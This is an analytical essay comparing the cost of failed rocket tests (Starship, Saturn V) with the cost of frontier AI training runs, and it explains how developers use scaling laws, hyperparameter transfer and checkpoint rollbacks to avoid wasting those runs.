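SpaceX's total spending on Starship puts an upper limit on the cost of a test flight. The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion* (2026) reported that the company had spent more than $15 billion on the program, including $3 billion in 2025. It launched five Starships that year, so it spent an average of $600 million per launch. But that money also paid for engineers, factories and launch sites, most of which SpaceX would have needed even if no flight had failed.

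At $90 million each, 15 complete Starships would have cost $1.35 billion, less than a tenth of the program's spending. Failed launches used a smaller share of the money for the Air Force's early missiles, perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

Judging from serial numbers, SpaceX started building roughly one Starship upper stage every two and a half months and one booster every three months between the first flight and the fifteenth. It has lately flown them more often, with four launches in under six months in 2026.

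### Licences and falling debris

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States and can stop them after an accident. The first Starship badly damaged its launch pad. The FAA required SpaceX to make 63 corrections before it could fly again, and the second Starship flew seven months after the first.

In January and March 2025, two Starships broke up and scattered debris near islands in the Caribbean, and airliners had to divert or wait. For the next flight, the FAA lengthened the zone it closed to aircraft from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and kept the launch away from the busiest travel hours. In 2026 SpaceX adopted a more southerly route, so that debris from a failed Starship would be more likely to fall into open water.

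These rules add to the cost of a failed test flight, but the annual launch limits have not held Starship back. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, the FAA raised the limit at SpaceX's Texas site from five launches a year to 25, and allowed up to 44 a year from a pad in Florida. SpaceX hoped to launch Starship 25 times in 2025 but launched it five times.

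Accident reviews have not always caused much delay either. The booster on Starship's twelfth flight failed to slow down and hit the water at high speed on 22 May 2026. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported that SpaceX could not fly again until it had investigated. The FAA closed its review on 13 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026), and SpaceX launched again 11 days later, 63 days after the twelfth flight. The following gap between flights was 66 days, so the review may have caused little or no delay.

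The longest gap between flights in the program, more than seven months, followed a successful one in October 2025. SpaceX used that time to prepare a redesigned Starship and a second launch pad.

SpaceX was more careful when a failure could have endangered people on the ground. It flew the first 13 Starships on paths just short of orbit, so a ship that lost its engines would fall back over the ocean. A ship that failed in orbit could come down almost anywhere along its path. When one of the ship's engines stopped early on the twelfth flight, a SpaceX commentator said the ship was on "a trajectory that we had analyzed", as quoted in The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026).

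SpaceX skipped a planned engine restart on that flight and made another flight short of orbit before attempting an orbital one. Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight* (2026) reported the licence for the first orbital flight, in September. One of the ship's engines shut down early on the orbital flight too, and SpaceX brought the ship down after about three hours instead of completing the planned six orbits. So although SpaceX is best known for flying first and fixing afterwards, it also works out some dangerous failures in advance.

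### The argument for losing some

SpaceX's first argument for its method is speed. Its *S-1/A* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a five-step process called "The Algorithm", which includes questioning requirements, removing unnecessary parts and shortening each cycle of work. SpaceX also separates flights meant for learning from flights that customers depend on by leaving Starship tests out of its "mission success rate", which covers only Falcon rockets.

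Flight is also the only complete test of some of Starship's hardest tasks. Engineers can heat a single heat shield tile on the ground, but they cannot send a whole ship through the atmosphere at orbital speed without flying it. Because SpaceX planned to discard most of the ships at sea, it could take risks with them. For the sixth and eleventh flights, it removed some heat shield tiles to see how the ship would perform without them. NASA would have had little reason to do that to a spacecraft it needed to rely on a few months later.

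SpaceX also needs a factory that can produce rockets quickly, whether or not the early ones survive. It wants Starship to launch satellites too large for its current rockets, and eventually to fly thousands of times a year. Some of the money it spends on test vehicles therefore also pays for learning to manufacture them.

SpaceX's booster landings improved through trial and error in 2026. On the twelfth flight, only one of the booster's engines restarted for landing. On the thirteenth, ten of the planned 13 lit, but five of those then stopped. On the fourteenth, several engines stopped during the descent, but the booster still splashed down under control. SpaceX used three boosters in about four months to make this progress, and the fourteenth flight also delivered satellites to orbit.

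Critics answer that building first can make a poor design harder to change. Hans Koenigsmann, formerly SpaceX's vice president of flight reliability, told Reuters that when a company builds up production before finishing the product, every change to the rocket also requires changing the factory. The Standard reports that test failures have led to hundreds of design changes to Starship. The Air Force had a similar problem with Thor, when it had to modify missiles already waiting at Cape Canaveral. Chris Quilty, who runs a space research firm, thought SpaceX was getting close but questioned whether it could succeed repeatedly.

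The Starship program has also cost far more than the roughly $400 million SpaceX spent developing its Falcon 9 rocket. That comparison is weak evidence about the test method, because Starship is much larger and SpaceX is trying to reuse both of its stages instead of only the booster.

The failures of early 2025 are better evidence for the critics. On three flights in a row, SpaceX lost the ship before it could complete its mission. After the first loss, the company found that vibration in flight had been several times stronger than in its ground tests. It ran a longer engine firing and made changes, but the next ship also lost its engines on the way up, which SpaceX attributed to a different fault.

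Nine months passed between the successful flights of November 2024 and August 2025. At $3 billion a year, the program spent about $2.3 billion in that time. Much of the work, including the design of the next version, would have been useful anyway. But if better ground testing could have saved two of those months, and half the spending in them was wasted, the savings would have been $250 million, nearly the cost of three Starships, not counting the vehicles themselves.

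Such delays matter to SpaceX. Trouble with Starship came first in the list of risks the company described to investors, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026).

### What separates the two programs

A Saturn V cost roughly ten times as much as a Starship after adjusting for inflation, but the price difference seems a less simple explanation when each rocket's price is compared with its program's spending.

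| | Saturn V | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one rocket | $110 million (about $900 million today) | About $90 million (estimate) |
| Program spending | About $3 billion a year (Apollo, mid-1960s) | $3 billion a year (2025) |
| One rocket's price in days of spending | 13 | 11 |
| Busiest period | 5 launches in 11 months | 4 launches in 6 months |
| Uncrewed launches before the first crew | 2 | 15 so far |

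NASA had a much larger budget in real terms, so losing one Saturn V would have cost Apollo about the same share of its budget as losing one Starship costs SpaceX. If the current Starship costs twice the estimate, SpaceX loses the larger share. The price of a rocket relative to the budget therefore doesn't explain why NASA flew fewer tests.

NASA built only 15 Saturn Vs, so each one used for a test was one fewer for the Moon. SpaceX has no such limit and expects to replace each version with a better one. This difference matters more than the rate of production, which doesn't explain why NASA cut its test flights. Mueller's schedule called for a new Saturn V every two months once production was under way, and NASA came close to that pace around the first Moon landing.

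Von Braun wanted at least ten uncrewed flights because the rocket would eventually carry a crew, so crew safety by itself is a reason for more test flights. But once NASA had decided to fly a crew on the third rocket, it had to find any fatal fault before that launch. The Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, had kept NASA from flying a crew for 21 months. Mueller told Klesius that this was the only time he really worried about reaching the Moon, because he feared the fire's political consequences.

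SpaceX has been more cautious with crews too. It flew its Crew Dragon capsule to orbit once without a crew, in 2019, before sending up two astronauts in 2020. That is fewer uncrewed flights than the Saturn V had, but NASA reviewed the capsule's design closely, and its Falcon 9 rocket had already flown more than 80 times.

The deadline and the limited supply of rockets best explain why Apollo cut its test flights, and the need to protect the crew best explains why it examined the remaining risks so thoroughly. NASA could also test on the ground much of what the Saturn V had to do. It used the two uncrewed flights partly to test a return to Earth at lunar speed, which it could not do on the ground. SpaceX has to learn how to bring both vehicles back intact, and it can keep practising without a crew aboard. That doesn't excuse the ships it lost on the way up in 2025, since reaching space was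 a problem NASA had largely solved with ground tests and two flights.

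## What does a frontier training run cost, and what is lost when one fails?

In AI, the nearest equivalent to launching a new rocket is the final training run, which produces a model meant for release. The most expensive run with a detailed public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the run cost $490 million.

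More than a year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers have probably paid for larger ones since, but they haven't published enough detail for outsiders to work out the cost. Many important models cost far less. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

### How Epoch AI estimates the cost

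Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that can be written in two steps:

chip-hours = arithmetic operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilisation for large runs.

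Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. A second method, which adds the cost of electricity to the value that the chips lost during the run, gives the same figure. But both methods rely on the 246 million chip-hours, which Epoch AI worked out largely from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement isn't evidence that this number is right.

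This figure may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and an H100 can do at most about 989 trillion a second in the number format usually used for training. To finish in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to average 57 percent of that maximum. xAI may have used a faster number format for some of the work. If it didn't, and the chips averaged 40 percent, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million.

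Epoch AI gives each of its compute estimates one of three confidence grades. It expects estimates with the best grade to be accurate to within a factor of three, and those with the worst to within a factor of 31. An error of up to a factor of three in either direction would put the cost of Grok 4 between about $160 million and $1.5 billion.

### Has the cost kept growing?

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The most expensive model they covered, OpenAI's GPT-4, was released in March 2023 and cost $40 million to train. They calculated that if the trend continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

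Later figures disagree about whether it has.

| Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Largest models, 2016 to 2023 | 2.4-fold |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (March 2023 to July 2025) | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4 to the record as of July 2026 | About 2-fold |
| Epoch AI's current trend (November 2026) | 3.5-fold |

The third row comes from *The price of the frontier*, in which Poleg charts Epoch AI's data and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is slower than the old trend, probably because no developer has released enough information about a larger run since Grok 4.

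The last row is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and fits the institute's other figures. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, so costs should have grown about 3.4-fold a year. Growth has therefore probably at least matched the 2024 estimate. If costs grow between 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest run at the end of 2026 would cost between $1.7 billion and $2.9 billion.

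Those are extrapolations, and earlier forecasts have been too high. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. All of OpenAI's final runs for released models that year cost about half that in total.

### Final runs are a small part of research computing

Research compute is all the computing a company uses to develop models. Besides final runs, companies use it to run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went to final runs at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their computing costs when they went public in January 2026.

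| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent (about $500 million) |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent (about $27 million) |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent (about $32 million) |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 percent.

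The three companies spent three to nine dollars on other research computing for each dollar they spent on final runs. We would expect this if expensive runs lead developers to do a lot of cheaper work first. But some of the other spending went to basic research and looking for new ideas, which developers would want to do even if final runs were cheap, so a company that spent nothing on avoiding failed runs might still have a similar split.

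### How the cost compares with budgets

Leading AI companies' budgets have grown about as fast as the cost of a training run. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $109 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the cost of a training run is growing 3.5-fold.

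| Trial | Cost | Budget | Days of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Atlas | $1.9 million | All Air Force ballistic missiles, about 1960 | 0.3 |
| Starship | About $90 million | Starship program, 2025 | 11 |
| Saturn V | $110 million | Apollo, mid-1960s | 13 |
| Run the size of Grok 4 | $490 million | Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 | 4.5 |
| Hypothetical larger run | $2 billion | Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 | 18 |

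A $2 billion run would take up about the same share of Anthropic's budget as a large rocket took of NASA's or takes of SpaceX's. It would take up a larger share of Anthropic's research spending, because the total budget also includes the cost of serving customers.

Revenue has grown even faster. In 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on research compute, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports. A run the size of Grok 4's would have cost 11 percent of that year's revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, and the same run would have cost 3 percent of that quarter's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company also had $131 billion on hand. A failed run would be a serious loss for such a company but wouldn't threaten its survival.

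Because budgets have kept pace, rising prices alone have given the leading companies little reason to train fewer models.

### The model survives its tests

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test copies of it very cheaply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, it charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At those prices, a test with a 2,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer would cost less than six cents, and a million such tests would cost $56,000, or about a hundredth of one percent of what xAI spent on training Grok 4. Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower than the price it charges.

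Tests of long tasks cost more. If a model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million while working on a software project, the test costs about $120. Ten thousand such tests would cost $1.2 million, still a small fraction of the cost of a large training run.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But developers mostly need to test their newest models, which may do more work on each task. CloudZero cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, cost roughly twice as much per task as the previous version.

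When a test reveals a fault, the developer can often correct it with more post-training and test the model again. If the correction makes things worse, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. This is the fly-fix-fly method under better conditions than aircraft designers had, because a failed test doesn't destroy the model.

Post-training has its own costs, though. Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for successful work, requires the model to generate many answers to learn from, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. Developers may also have to repeat pretraining to correct some faults, for instance if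 the network's design limits what the model can learn.

A training run is therefore a test of the recipe for making a model (the data, the network design and the training settings). Tests of the finished model are separate and cost far less. By Thomke and Bell's square-root rule, a developer with $1 billion of avoidable cost should run more than 130,000 tests if each costs six cents, but only one or two if each costs $490 million.

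### The loss from a failed run

Most of the equipment survives a failed run. xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus supercomputer, whose hardware had cost an estimated $7 billion by March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The run cost about 7 percent as much. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's hardware at $800 million and its training run at $40 million, a similar proportion.

If engineers notice a problem during the run, they can restart from the last good checkpoint. Suppose a $490 million run lasts 100 days, or $4.9 million a day. Going back three days would waste about $15 million, or 3 percent of the total. Abandoning the run halfway would waste $245 million. The developer loses the full amount only if the fault was there from the start, nobody noticed it until the end, and the finished model has no other use. A disappointing model may still be good enough to sell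 at a lower price.

The developer could also have used the chips to serve customers. In 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion from customers and spent $2.7 billion on the computing to serve them, about $1.67 of revenue per dollar of computing. At that rate, and with enough demand, $490 million of chip time could have brought in about $800 million. The figures for chip time also leave out the researchers' work. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of total development cost.

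A failed run can also waste months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later, with newer chips and better methods. So a developer that discovers a fatal fault at the end of a very long run could lose most of a year.

Repeating the run needn't take as long. OpenAI's data centres have the capacity of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Using all of it, OpenAI could do as much computation in six days as Grok 4's entire training required. It couldn't stop serving its customers, but with a tenth of that capacity it could repeat a run of that size in two months. Current runs are probably larger and would take longer.

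For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the delay from a failed run may cost more than the wasted computing. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a month's delay to a new model reduced one month's revenue by 9 percent, the company would lose more than $490 million. To match the cost of a $2 billion run, the delay would have to reduce that month's revenue by about 35 percent. Some customers would wait for the new model, but others could switch to a competitor.

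Competitors are close behind. A news report from August 2026, quoted in *GPT 6*, describes AI as an industry that "measures technical leads in weeks". Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A leading developer that lost that much time could fall well behind its rivals, and a free model could be about as good as its own, at least in cyber capabilities.

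Delay can therefore be a greater loss than the trial itself, as it could be for Thor and Atlas. But an AI developer can often save part of a failing run, whereas the Air Force could recover very little from a failing missile.

### How often developers train and release models

Developers don't usually announce when they begin pretraining, so outsiders can only roughly count large training runs. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that by the start of 2027 about 30 notable models, each from a new training run, would each have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first passed that level in February 2025, so the projection implies a little more than one model a month for the whole industry, or about three a year per developer if five leading developers trained them all. Many of these would not be among the largest runs, since 10²⁶ operations is a fifth of Grok 4's total.

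Evidence from individual companies roughly agrees with this. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud, which it released as GPT-5.5. By late August OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. If Astra also needed new pretraining, the company finished two pretraining runs for its main models within about half a year. xAI may be training models more often. Musk said in April 2026 that seven models of various sizes were in training at Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus.

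New releases come more often than this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 about three months later and version 5.2 in November. The version numbers and short gaps suggest, but don't prove, that all three share one pretrained model. Some outside observers suspect the same of Anthropic's Opus series from version 4 to version 4.8. According to Sacra, OpenAI's GPT-6 line includes Astra, Sol, Luna and an updated Sol.

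So a leading developer probably starts one to three of its largest pretraining runs a year, about as often as the Air Force launched an Atlas in 1957. Its other iterations are more frequent. It releases a new or improved model every two or three months, and its engineers can change and test unreleased versions far more often.

Even for runs this expensive, price may not be the main reason developers do so few. Anthropic's computing budget for the third quarter of 2026 would have covered nearly five runs at $2 billion each, if the company had spent it on nothing else. But a run takes months, and developers gain little by starting another of the same size until they have more chips, better data or a better method. So they would have reason to do few of these runs even if each cost much less.

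## How do AI developers avoid wasting a large training run?

A developer that starts its largest training runs only one to three times a year has too few of them to find the best data and settings at full size, so its researchers test these on small models and calculate what would happen in a large one. Denain and Wu found that experimental computing, which includes these tests, costs more than the final runs. During a large run, engineers watch for faults and return to a checkpoint when they find one.

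### Fitting a scaling law

During pretraining, a model's loss measures how wrong its predictions of the next piece of text are, so a lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's loss falls in a regular way as developers increase its size, its data or the computing used to train it. For computing, the usual formula is a power law:

L = F + A × C^(−α)

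Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *F* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, *A* sets how far above the floor the loss of a small run ends, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute increases. Researchers estimate *F*, *A* and α from small runs. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| Run | Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
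|---|---|---|---|
| Small run 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Small run 2 | 10 | 3.10 | 1.60 |
| Small run 3 | 100 | 2.78 | 1.28 |
| Planned large run | 1,000,000 | 2.02 (forecast) | 0.52 (forecast) |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80 percent as much. If each later reduction is also 80 percent of the one before, the reductions add up to 0.40 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.0, so the floor is 3.50 − 2.0 = 1.5. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.8, which makes α about 0.097. The planned run uses 10,000 times as much compute as the third small run, or four more tenfold increases, so its forecast loss is 1.5 + 1.28 × 0.8⁴ = 2.02.

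With more than three runs, researchers can subtract the floor and plot the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a power law then appears as a nearly straight line, whose slope gives α. Researchers can repeat this for several training recipes and choose the one with the lowest forecast loss. They can also check the large run's actual loss against the forecast, since a much higher loss would suggest a fault.

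Small errors matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. If the third run had ended at 2.80 instead of 2.78, the same method would put the floor at 1.9 and forecast a loss of 2.18. That error of 0.02 in one small run would raise the forecast by 0.16, as much as cutting the planned run's compute to about a sixteenth would under the original formula.

Three runs are just enough to fit the formula's three unknown numbers, so none are left to check it against. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes two remedies: keeping some small runs out of the fit to see whether the formula predicts them, and repeating runs from different random starting points. Neither helps if the developer later changes the data or training method, because the large run may then follow a different curve.

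### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI used this kind of formula for GPT-4 because, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning of the specific model isn't feasible for very large training runs.

OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. At GPT-4's estimated training cost of $40 million, each of these small runs would have cost about $4,000 or less. The researchers used the power law to predict GPT-4's final loss on company code that they had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate and showed the match in a chart, but did not state the size of the error.

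OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the results for one group, where the prediction was very accurate. Most of the other predictions were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

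OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run started and registered its HumanEval predictions before the run finished. Neither forecast used any results from the run. The forecasts tested whether the method worked, but the published account doesn't show that OpenAI used them to decide whether to start the run.

### Copying settings from a small model

A forecast from small runs is useful only if engineers also choose suitable settings for the large model. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. A rate that is too low wastes computing power, while one that is too high can make the loss start rising and never recover, which engineers call divergence.

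The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best rate changed about tenfold as they made the layers of a simple network 32 times wider. The largest network performed very badly or diverged when they trained it at the smallest network's best rate.

In a method called hyperparameter transfer, developers adjust each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width. Each training step then changes the layers of a small model and a large one by about the same amount, and the best overall learning rate is nearly the same for both. Developers can find good settings on the small model and copy them to the large one without tuning the large model.

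| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (350 million parameters) | 13 million parameters | About one full pretraining of BERT-large |
| A version of GPT-3 (6.7 billion parameters) | 40 million parameters | 7 percent of the large model's pretraining |

For BERT, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a small model. Trying them all on BERT-large would have taken 256 full training runs. Tuning made up a much smaller share of the cost for the GPT-3 model, because the small model can stay about the same size as the large one grows.

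Under the break-even rule for prior analysis, a developer who plans only one run benefits from spending 7 percent of the run's cost on tuning if this lowers the chance of losing the run by more than 7 percentage points. The reduction could be much larger, since training diverged when Yang and colleagues copied settings to BERT without applying their adjustments.

The GPT-3 result is harder to interpret. The tuned model performed about as well as a published model twice its size. But the researchers' own comparison model mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. Tuning on a small model also had not prevented numerical problems that made the tuned model diverge frequently, so the researchers trained it with more precise arithmetic than they used for the comparison model. Some of the improvement may have come from these two differences.

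### Choosing data for a model that doesn't exist yet

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in detail the training of six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. The team used small experiments to decide the main features of pretraining in advance, because pretraining would use most of the computing.

Some of these experiments gave unclear answers. To decide how much text the largest model should process before each update, the team compared two amounts on three small models. Halving the amount lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent, but on text the models had not trained on, the improvement was about 1 percent or less, and one model got slightly worse. The team chose the smaller amount.

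It also compared three mixtures of training data. For each mixture, the team trained 33 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to their losses on several kinds of text. A second formula, fitted to earlier experiments, converted those losses into scores on 13 tests. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so the 99 small runs together used no more than about 1.2 percent of the compute needed to pretrain the team's 32-billion-parameter model.

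In actual runs with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture with many examples of instructions and answers scored best, averaging 40.5, while a mixture with more web text scored worst, at 36.6. The formulas predicted the opposite ranking for a model with 31.2 billion parameters, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. If that prediction is right, using the mixture that scored best in the small runs would have produced a lower-scoring large model.

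The team followed the forecast and trained its larger models on mixtures based on the web-heavy one, so its results can't show whether the instruction-heavy mixture would have done worse. The forecast also extrapolated far, to a model 20 times larger than the largest of the small models and trained on about 340 times as much text.

### When a run goes wrong midway

A large training run uses thousands of chips that must work in step, so one broken chip can stop all of them. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that hardware failed almost every week during a run on 480 chips. The engineers kept four spare machines ready, replaced the faulty machine with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

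Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware caused 78 percent of the failures.

Meta also published a log of an earlier run, which trained a 175-billion-parameter model called OPT-175B. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes at least 35 manual restarts and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones over two months. The engineers replaced over 100 machines. *opt 175b*, a technical note on the run, puts its length at 63 days and estimates that the job was running for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. If Meta had to pay for the chips while they were idle, the interruptions added roughly 70 to 90 percent to the cost of computing. A run can therefore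 waste a lot of money even if the engineers never lose the model.

Training can also become unstable. A loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss, may disappear after a few steps or ruin the model. The OPT engineers recovered from divergences by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler training method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM run had about 20 spikes. Engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

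*K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, describes rolling back only for wide spikes and training through narrow ones. In that run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. Only 52 percent did in the most similar K2-Horizon model, perhaps because the team kept that model's learning rate high for longer. The timing of spikes in one model was therefore a poor guide to their timing in the next.

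For the largest K2-Horizon model, engineers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a program examined the recent losses every half hour. If the loss stayed too high for ten steps and rose far enough over those steps, the program restarted training from an earlier checkpoint. Over 450,000 steps of pretraining, the run went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times. The largest of these rollbacks was 4,217 steps, just under 1 percent of the run, or about $4.6 million of its $490 million cost.

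Engineers needed many attempts to get past one problem. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers restarted the run from step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place until they went back to step 196,000. Training then got past that point but ran into trouble again about a thousand steps later. After more than forty restarts from step 200,500, engineers went back to step 200,000, and that worked.

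The engineers solved both problems by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, without first needing to find the cause. Repeating the 250 steps between checkpoints on a $490 million run would cost about $270,000. So even on a very expensive project, engineers used trial and error where each attempt was cheap, as we would expect if the cost of each test affects how much developers rely on prior analysis.

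### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Most early work on scaling laws concerned pretraining. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, where progress is harder to forecast because the model generates much of its own training data as it improves.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study this on mathematics problems. They replaced the power law with an S-shaped curve, which suits a success rate because it levels off:

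gain so far = total possible gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. If *B* is 2, the model has made 90 percent of its possible gain when *C* is three times *M*.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted performance over the next 50,000. For a larger model, they used 16,000 chip-hours to predict performance up to 45,000. Both forecasts closely matched the results on problems held back from training. Across three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling on the success rate varied by about 0.02 either way, so a difference smaller than that between two recipes could be chance.

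These forecasts extended only two or three times beyond the data, while OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extended 10,000 times. They also relied on the beginning of the same run, so the developer had to pay for a large part of it before forecasting the rest. But the researchers mostly compared methods in runs of up to 16,000 hours, about a sixth of the largest. These were long enough to show that some methods that started slowly would eventually do better. The researchers also found a fault: the software generating answers and the software training the model calculated slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer to reduce this mismatch raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

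Other studies found less regular behaviour. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one Qwen model and one Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer that forecasts only the skill it is training could therefore miss damage to other skills. The paper also fitted curves to early training, and how accurately they predicted later training depended on the training data and the type of task.

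*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tried to use pretraining to forecast the results of reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance at a fixed reference point well, but its rate of improvement with more reinforcement learning varied much more, for reasons the paper's formula didn't capture.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. It fitted accurate formulas to agents learning a survival game called Craftax, but the best achievable performance did not follow a single power law throughout training. This evidence comes from one game, not from language models, but it is a reason to check each new kind of task separately.

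### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Customers care about what a model can do, and its loss is only an indirect guide to that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with scale. Performance closely fit a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

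Extrapolating from smaller models can give the wrong forecast. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The number of attempts a model gets at each problem can also affect a forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied a formula like OpenAI's to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The success rate improved more steeply with compute when models had more attempts, so researchers can choose a number of attempts that makes the success rate easier to predict. But customers may need a correct answer on the first attempt.

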